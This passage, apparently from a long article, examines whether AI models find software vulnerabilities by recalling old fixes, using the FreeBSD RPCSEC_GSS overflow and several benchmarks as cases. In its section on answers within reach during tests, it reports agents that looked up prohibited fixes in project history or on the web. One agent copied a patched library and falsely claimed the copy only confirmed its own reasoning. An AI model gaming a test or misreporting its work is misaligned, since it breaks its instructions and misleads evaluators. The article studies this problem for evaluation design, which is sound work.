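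Even if the model had seen the fix, it may not have remembered or used it. In the recitation tests described earlier, models reproduced almost nothing about randomly chosen CVEs and commits, and CVE-2007-3999 is much more like those than like Heartbleed. But the model only had to recognize the function, so these results don't rule out that it remembered the fix.

No public text described the missing check in FreeBSD's function, so even a model that fully recalled the old bug would have had to connect two functions with different names and notice that the check was missing. That is a small step, because both functions contain an identical line. By Palavalli and colleagues' definition, the 2007 fix would contaminate a test that contained the FreeBSD function, because it points to the right answer for that case. The critics are therefore right that this bug is poor evidence of unaided analysis,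 even if the word "retrieval" goes further than the evidence.

The model may also have had access to the old fix. FreeBSD's source tree includes MIT's version of *svc_auth_gss.c*, which presumably contains the fix. Carlini and colleagues gave their agents the source code of the project under test. If their copy included that file, an agent could have compared the two functions without remembering anything. The disclosure page includes the final report but not the model's intermediate work, so readers can't check whether this happened.

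### An old pattern in a new place

A second view is that the model applied a general rule about unchecked lengths, which it could do without any memory of Kerberos. Heartbleed illustrates the same rule, although there the program read too much memory and here it wrote too much.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 finds flaws partly by "looking at past fixes to find similar bugs that weren't addressed". Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) gives an example from GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Random test inputs and manual analysis had found nothing, so the model read the project's commit history. After finding a flaw, it looked for a similar one elsewhere in the code.

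In the GhostScript case, the model had access to the project's history during the search and used it as a human would. If the model opened an old fix during the run, there is no need to guess whether that fix was in the training data. For the FreeBSD bug, there is no comparable account of how the model arrived at the function.

### A bug that any capable reviewer could see

Other critics argue that the flaw is easy to find. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed the function in isolation to eight models, most of them small or inexpensive, and all eight flagged it. The prompt explained that the function handles data from the network, and seven of the models correctly calculated that 96 bytes of the buffer remained. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

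That number is weak evidence that they read the code. The Zero Day Initiative's advisory ignores the header and says that the overflow starts at lengths above 128 bytes, so a model repeating it would have given the wrong threshold. But MIT's corrected patch does account for the header, so they could have remembered the patch instead.

The success rate looks less impressive next to the results for the repaired function. After a reader's suggestion, Fort ran six of the models three times on each version:

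| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Cleared the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In 12 of 18 runs, the models called the repaired function vulnerable. They often argued that a negative length could get past the new check, but the length can't be negative. A model that recognized the old bug and overlooked the repair would produce false alarms, but so would one that finds fault with any code it reviews. Only GPT-OSS-120b distinguished the vulnerable and repaired versions every time.

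Finding the vulnerable function in a large program is harder than seeing the flaw in that function. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanner company Semgrep, tested five models eight times each. When given the whole file, none fully described the flaw. GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two runs. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned it in seven runs, but never as its main finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time. When given only the function, all three flagged it in every run.

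Semgrep's scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. For full marks, an answer had to include the 400-byte limit or the resulting size of the overflow, but FreeBSD enforces that limit in another file. The result for the function alone is also less informative than it seems, because a model shown only one function names the right function whenever it reports a flaw.

The whole-file results are evidence against effortless recognition, at least for these models. If the FreeBSD code had immediately triggered recall of the Kerberos bug, Opus 4.6 should have reported it first. Mythos Preview may have memorized more.

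Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports better results with a more systematic search. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 first divided the file into chunks. Separate agents then examined one chunk each and could open other files. Both models found the flaw in three out of three runs. The agent that found it had been assigned chunk 30 of 42, which consisted of the faulty function. Vidoc, which also sells security tools, doesn't report how many false alarms the other chunks produced. False alarms can be a serious problem. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, two open models searched about 50 FreeBSD files, and the flaw turned up only on a second run, buried among false alarms.

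Many models can therefore find the flaw, but someone or something has to direct their attention to it. flyingpenguin suggests that a human did this by pointing Mythos at the RPCSEC_GSS code. By Carlini's account, however, the agents scanned hundreds of kernel files over several hours. In an email to the blog, Carlini described changing the target from Linux to FreeBSD, not choosing a file. Carlini also told the blog that Anthropic had presented the case mainly to show that the model could write an exploit, not that it could detect the flaw.

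The retrieval claim is also weaker if the bug was easy to find, although flyingpenguin argues both points. If a reviewer can see the flaw by reading some 50 lines of code, a model could find it without remembering the 2007 fix. Memory could still have played a part, since the small models may have seen the fix too.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Outsiders could remove the overflow from the function, for instance by enlarging the buffer to 512 bytes or making an earlier function reject anything over 96 bytes. A model that analyzes the code should then stop reporting the overflow, while one that relies on memory of the Kerberos bug might still report it. Fort's results show that many models flag safe code anyway, so the test also needs a control group of newly written functions with the same structure, changed in the same ways. If a model wrongly flagged 60% of the safe FreeBSD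 variants and 35% of the safe control variants, familiarity could plausibly explain the difference of 25 percentage points.

Researchers can't tell from a single bug how much familiarity with old fixes helps models find new bugs in general. They would need to test models on many unknown bugs of similar difficulty, some that resemble a publicly fixed bug and some that don't. If models found both kinds equally often, old fixes would not be helping them much.

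Anthropic could also search its training data for the 2007 material, which would show whether the model was exposed to it but not whether the exposure helped. The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a smaller model, one with the Kerberos advisory and patch and one without, and compare how often they find the FreeBSD flaw and other overflows. The first copy would have learned the general pattern if it did better than the second on all overflows, but only that specific case if it did better on just the FreeBSD function.

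These tests can distinguish retrieval from the other two explanations. The boundary between applying a pattern and analyzing code is less clear, because a reviewer who checks every incoming length is doing both. Subtler bugs help more with that distinction. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, that depends on an interaction between two mistakes in how OpenBSD tracks received data. flyingpenguin names no closely matching earlier bug, and only one of Fort's eight models fully explained the flaw from the isolated code. The flaw is better evidence of analysis than the FreeBSD bug, although an obscure precedent may exist.

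### Variant analysis

Security researchers deliberately look for new bugs that resemble old ones. In variant analysis, they start from a known flaw and its fix, work out what made the code unsafe, and then search for the same mistake elsewhere. It may appear in copies of the code or in unrelated code that follows the same pattern. Researchers must check each match separately, because a copy may already be fixed, or a limit elsewhere may make the mistake harmless.

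People did some of this in 2007. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists fixes for Kerberos and for librpcsecgss, a separate package with the same faulty function. In an advisory on another flaw that year, MIT warned that other libraries derived from the older SunRPC code might also be vulnerable.

A search of FreeBSD at that time would probably have found nothing, because the project didn't add its version of the code until 2008. Someone would have had to search again later or compare the imported code with MIT's repaired version. Apparently nobody did, or nobody noticed the difference, for more than 17 years. Carlini's report then used the same method within FreeBSD, pointing out that the version for ordinary programs had the same undersized buffer.

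Whether the model remembered the Kerberos flaw matters little to FreeBSD's users. Attackers could have taken over some of their servers, and now there is a patch. If models do retain thousands of old fixes and can match them to forgotten copies of the flawed code, that ability is useful because no human reviewer can remember so many. A company scanning private code would benefit less, and the FreeBSD case doesn't show how well a model finds flaws without a precedent.

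### Why lists of discoveries give no recall

Measuring recall, the share of existing flaws that a model finds, requires knowing how many flaws exist, and a list of new discoveries doesn't show that. Carlini and colleagues report several dozen further findings from about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, but nobody knows whether the code contained 50 flaws or 5,000.

Precision is easier to estimate, because people can check the reports. When Mythos scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it reported five vulnerabilities. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the project's developers confirmed one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, so precision was 20%. Mythos may have missed many other flaws, or there may have been few left to find. daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer,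 says that earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes.

Two independent searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of recall, the share of all flaws that a search finds. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The first search found 12 of the second's 30, so its recall is about 40%. Its 40 flaws are then about 40% of the total, so the code contains about 100. But two AI systems will probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and the estimated recall is too high.

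Public credits don't allow even this estimate for FreeBSD. The project published eight security advisories in April 2026. According to Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Carlini found the flaws in three of them using Claude, and AISLE found the flaws in another three. Taken literally, the lack of overlap would mean each search had a recall of zero. More likely, a flaw found by both would be credited to only one, and Anthropic was still withholding other findings until developers could fix them.

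Published examples are also only a selection of what the model found. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so the public can't tell how many of the others closely resemble an older bug like CVE-2007-3999.

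## How can an evaluation be built so that memory does not help?

The most reliable way is to test models on private code with flaws that nobody has published, and to block internet access during the test. This is expensive, so most researchers use cheaper designs that block only some kinds of exposure. A model may have seen the vulnerable code, its fix, text about the flaw, or the benchmark's own label. The table shows whether each design blocks them:

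| Design | Code | Fix | Text about the flaw | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs from after the cutoff | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Private code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New flaws in public code | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Old flaws in altered code | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Patched pairs | No | No | No | No |
| Safe code that looks suspicious | No | No | No | No |

In the first four rows, the labels stay unknown only until a developer trains a model on the test.

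### Renewing the test with recent CVEs

Wang, Jacob and colleagues (*SecureMind*, 2025) built a tool that assembles a new test for each model. The user enters the model's training cutoff, and the tool collects code from six public sources, such as GitHub and the National Vulnerability Database, keeping only samples published after that date. It can also alter the code in 14 ways, for example by adding unused code or giving a vulnerable function a harmless-sounding name. The researchers tested ten models on more than 16,000 samples from eight classes of memory errors.

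The date filter keeps out advisories and labels, but the vulnerable code may have been public for years. The sample count also overstates how many flaws the test contains. If the tool applied all 14 alterations to every sample, each flaw would appear 15 times, and 16,000 samples would represent about 1,100 flaws.

Renewing the test set makes models harder to compare. If each model gets its own set, one may get easier cases than another. If all models share a set, it has to start after the latest training cutoff among them, which may leave few cases. *JavaVulBench* keeps a common set but also reports each model's score on the cases from after its own cutoff.

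A test set needs regular renewal because later models may have trained on it. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary programming tasks, in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later, citing leakage into training data and flawed tests (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench, a benchmark of flaws in programs that run on blockchains, and recommended using either vulnerabilities found after the models were trained or previously undisclosed ones.

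### HoF-Bench and the exact-match rule

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 95 public CVEs that an AI analyzer from the researchers' employer, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects. The models received the source code and were told which one to seven files to examine, but they got no CVE numbers, descriptions or fixes. A finding counted only if it named the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE. With a deliberately simple scanner, the best of ten small or inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs (68%) in four passes. Each model found about 12 to 20 fewer CVEs in a single pass than in four.

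Like other checks of a model's reasons, the exact-match rule filters out lucky guesses but not memorized answers. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that they can't rule out contamination. They don't list the models' training cutoffs or report scores by date.

The published data should allow at least a rough check for memorization. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 120B, one of the ten models, in August 2025, so it can't have memorized the advisory for any CVE disclosed after that. It found 52 of the 95 CVEs. If it did as well on the later CVEs as on any earlier ones, memorized advisories probably contributed little to its score.

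The results by language are weak evidence in the same direction. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript CVEs but 31% of those in C, although the C projects include OpenSSL and curl, which are probably among the best documented in any training set. C code may be so much harder that its difficulty hides a benefit from memory.

AISLE sells vulnerability-detection systems, and this conflict of interest matters most in the choice of cases. AISLE's own analyzer, which also uses language models, had already found every flaw in the set. The set therefore excludes flaws that such analyzers miss, so the 68% can't be used to estimate recall on all flaws. The scanner also follows an AISLE design, and a larger GPT-5.6 model judged the matches without a human audit. Simecek and colleagues disclose this conflict and published the data so that others could check their choices.

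### Private code

Testing models on private code with unpublished flaws prevents all four kinds of exposure, provided the code contains no copied open-source code. The five models that Dozono and colleagues tested did much worse on private code than on public code, though other differences between the two sets may explain part of the drop.

Companies rarely share their code and its flaws, so researchers may have to write their own. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) reports that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The programs average 16,900 lines. The researchers turned them into 262 test programs by adding various protections against analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of five models, fully solved 31.5% of these. Versions of the same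 program aren't independent, so this figure is less precise than it would be for 262 unrelated programs.

Outsiders can't check a private test's labels or tell whether its code is unusually hard. To test a commercial model, testers also have to send the code to the company that runs it. The test stays private only if the company doesn't train on that code.

### New flaws in public code

Inserting new flaws into existing open-source projects takes less work than writing whole programs. For the first version of CWE-bench, Collinear AI (2026), which sells tests and training material to AI developers, inserted known kinds of flaws into well-known projects and kept the 100 tasks private. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 47% of the tasks, and every agent failed on 18 of them.

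In one task, an application failed to revoke access tokens properly. Three of four leading agents fixed the flaw in the publicly documented places but missed a new one that the testers had added. Collinear AI concludes that the agents recognized the known version of the flaw without working out where else it appeared. That may be right, but an agent that remembered nothing could also have fixed the obvious places and missed the added one. The testers would have to build the same task in an unfamiliar project to separate the two explanations.

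Collinear AI also points out that the models' training covered these projects and kinds of flaws, yet the models still fail more than half of the tasks. Memory therefore isn't enough, but it may still help. If a tester deletes a length check from a popular library, a model that has memorized the original file has in effect seen the repaired version, and it may flag the missing check without working out why the check matters. Testers can reduce this advantage by writing a new feature that contains the flaw, because then there is no original to memorize.

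A second version, *CWE-bench v2* (2026), followed in November, with the public and private tasks described earlier. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks. If later models do better on those but not on the private ones, the public tasks have probably leaked into the models' training data.

Even newly written flaws stop guarding against memorization once they are published, because later models can train on them. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated security tools, used 63 hand-written flaws. The best agents of early 2026 correctly repaired about 45 of them, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). Team Atlanta attributes the improvement since 2025 to more capable models and agents. That is probably the main reason, but newer models may also have trained on material about the competition.

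### Old flaws in altered code

Researchers can also reuse real flaws and change the code around them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, first measured how often agents write almost the same repair as the original developers. They used SEC-bench, a collection of 300 repair tasks in C and C++, and this similarity score:

DiffBLEU = α × B + β × K + γ × S + δ × D

B measures how many short sequences of tokens the two patches share, and K does the same with more weight on the programming language's keywords. S compares the structure of the code around the changes, and D compares how values flow through it. The four Greek letters are weights. The score ignores comments and the wording of error messages, and it treats added and deleted lines separately.

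On average, 25% of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers'. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization. But many flaws have one natural repair, such as a comparison before a copy, and two programmers working independently might write it in the same place. In one example, an agent and the developers of the image library OpenEXR added the same check at the same point. The study would need a baseline for such coincidences, such as the similarity of patches for flaws that developers fixed after the model's cutoff.

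Agents also produced more of these similar patches than the underlying model did alone. The researchers suggest that agents supply better context, which helps the model recall the fix. Better context would also help a model work out the fix by analysis, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

To build PatchBench, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and changed the code where the repair belongs. They also checked every reference patch by hand. An agent can no longer copy the historical patch word for word, but remembering what caused the flaw still helps because the cause hasn't changed.

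The top three agents solved only about half of the 213 resulting tasks in PatchBench, whereas Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 97.3% of SEC-bench. SEC-bench checks only whether one known input still crashes the program, and by that standard the top three agents also passed more than 97% of PatchBench. Their scores fell to about half because PatchBench also used other inputs to test whether the flaw was really gone and the program still worked. There is no sign that the altered code itself made the agents fail, although the two sets contain different tasks and scores this close to 100% can hide a small effect.

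### Patched pairs and suspicious safe code

Patched pairs expose models that flag both versions, but not those that have memorized the fixing commit. Testers could make memorizing the official patch less useful by adding a third version that fixes the flaw differently. For Heartbleed, this version might add a check in the calling function. A model that only looks for the remembered lines would wrongly label it vulnerable.

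*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) contains 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look suspicious. Both come from 26 public Python projects that their developers made vulnerable on purpose for teaching and competitions. (*RealVuln* is unrelated to *RealVul*, the study of PHP applications.) In one trap, a login function passes user input to a database library in a way that resembles SQL injection, but the library handles the input safely.

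Pellew and Raza accept that models have probably trained on these projects, but argue that the traps limit the benefit. A model that remembers only that a certain file contains flaws will not know which parts of the file are safe. That is correct, but a model may also remember the exact flaw, especially in teaching projects, for which people publish step-by-step solutions. Such a model can report the flaw without flagging the traps.

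Suppose a model remembers 300 of the 676 flaws exactly, reports those, and does nothing else. Its precision (P) is 1 and its recall (R) is 0.44. The benchmark's main measure, F3, gives recall much more weight than precision:

F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R) × 100

The model would score 47.0 without having analyzed any code. The best general-purpose model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 51.7.

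The traps are also too few to affect this measure much. A scanner that reported all 676 flaws and all 120 traps would have a precision of 0.85 and an F3 of 98.3, so flagging every trap would lower its score by less than two points. False alarms elsewhere in the code also count, and they can lower the score much more. Researchers should report the share of traps a model flagged separately, to show whether it distinguishes safe code from vulnerable code.

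Pellew and Raza note that people wrote the projects before AI-generated code was common, which they consider relevant to contamination. The tested models therefore can't have written the code, but older code is more likely to be in their training data. A planned second version will include projects published after the models' cutoffs, which would address contamination more directly.

As with HoF-Bench, the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Their company's scanner, Kolega.Dev, ranks first by F3, which they chose as the main measure, but sixth by F1. They disclose this interest and report both measures.

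### Answers within reach during the test

An agent doesn't need to remember a fix if it can look it up during the test. Testers usually download a project and reset it to the last version before the fix, but the downloaded history may still contain the later commits. A changelog or test file from a newer version may also describe the flaw. With internet access, the agent can read the advisory or download the current version.

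Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, measured how often this happened in a benchmark run by Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools. In this benchmark, agents write missing or faulty parts of real projects, and tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure. The instructions prohibited searching the project's history or the web for the fix. Compagna reports 182 confirmed cases in which an agent recovered an existing fix anyway:

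| Source of the fix | Cases |
|---|---|
| Recalled from training | 137 |
| Project history or the web | 39 |
| Repaired copy in the working files | 6 |

(The counts on the leaderboard in the same post add up to 202, and the post doesn't explain the difference.) Two older combinations of agent and model account for 35 of the 39 cases in the second row, so the instructions may have had more effect on newer ones. But instructions cover only the routes that testers think of. In one case, an agent found a patched copy of the library among the installed packages, wrote that it confirmed what the agent had already worked out, and then copied the code character for character. Nothing in the agent's earlier steps supported that claim.

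Compagna identified recalled fixes by looking for details that an agent could hardly have invented, such as comments of several hundred characters that matched the official fix, or CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. Such details are much stronger evidence of recall than similarity between two short patches, but this method misses fixes that a model remembered and wrote in its own words.

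By contrast, seven older models failed to recite any of the PrimeVul commits or functions. The newer models are larger or better trained, and an agent working in a project sees much more of the surrounding code, which may help it recall the rest.

After the audit, Endor Labs published corrected scores for its newest combinations:

| Agent and model | Working code, before | Working code, after | Secure code, before | Secure code, after |
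|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 73.7% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Cursor, Opus 4.8 | 84.9% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 16.3% | 14.0% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5% | 79.3% | 16.9% | 17.9% |

These drops don't measure inflation. Endor Labs also corrected its security scoring, which is how Gemini could gain a point. The set of tasks seems to have changed too, because the percentages match 166 tasks before the audit and 179 after. And the company apparently counts a recalled solution as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without remembering the fix. The corrected scores may therefore underestimate what the models can do without relying on memory.

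Recall may be increasing. In November 2026, Endor Labs removed 63 solutions by Claude Fable 5.2 because of recall (*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*). In the June results, no combination had more than 30 confirmed cases of any kind.

Leakage during a test is easier to prevent than memorization. Testers can copy only the files of the vulnerable version, without the project's history, and delete any installed copies of the project. They can block the network and search the whole environment for lines from the fix before the test starts. Some also give agents only a few tools, such as those for reading, searching and editing files. This removes other ways to find the answer, but the agent may do worse than it would in normal use.

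### What to report

Many studies don't include enough information for readers to judge the effect of memory. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and found data leakage in 57% of them. Only about a fifth of the papers with leakage discussed it.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a ranking of coding models without a record of how its makers checked the benchmark. The record would include leakage checks and a second score on a cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one. For vulnerability tests, that second score should cover the cases a model is least likely to have seen. A report on an invented test of 200 flaws might include these details:

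| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, with a stated training cutoff of March 2026 |
| Fix or advisory public before the cutoff | 140 flaws, 63 found: 45% (95% interval 37% to 53%) |
| Fix and advisory public only after the cutoff | 60 flaws, 21 found: 35% (95% interval 24% to 48%) |
| Age of the code | 52 of the 60 newer flaws were in code that was public before the cutoff |
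| Access during the test | No internet, no project history, no installed copies of the project |

An overall score of 42% would hide the difference between the two groups. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The second and third rows use the date of the first public fix or advisory, whichever came earlier. The model may have known most of the code behind the 35% score, so that score could still be too high for private code.
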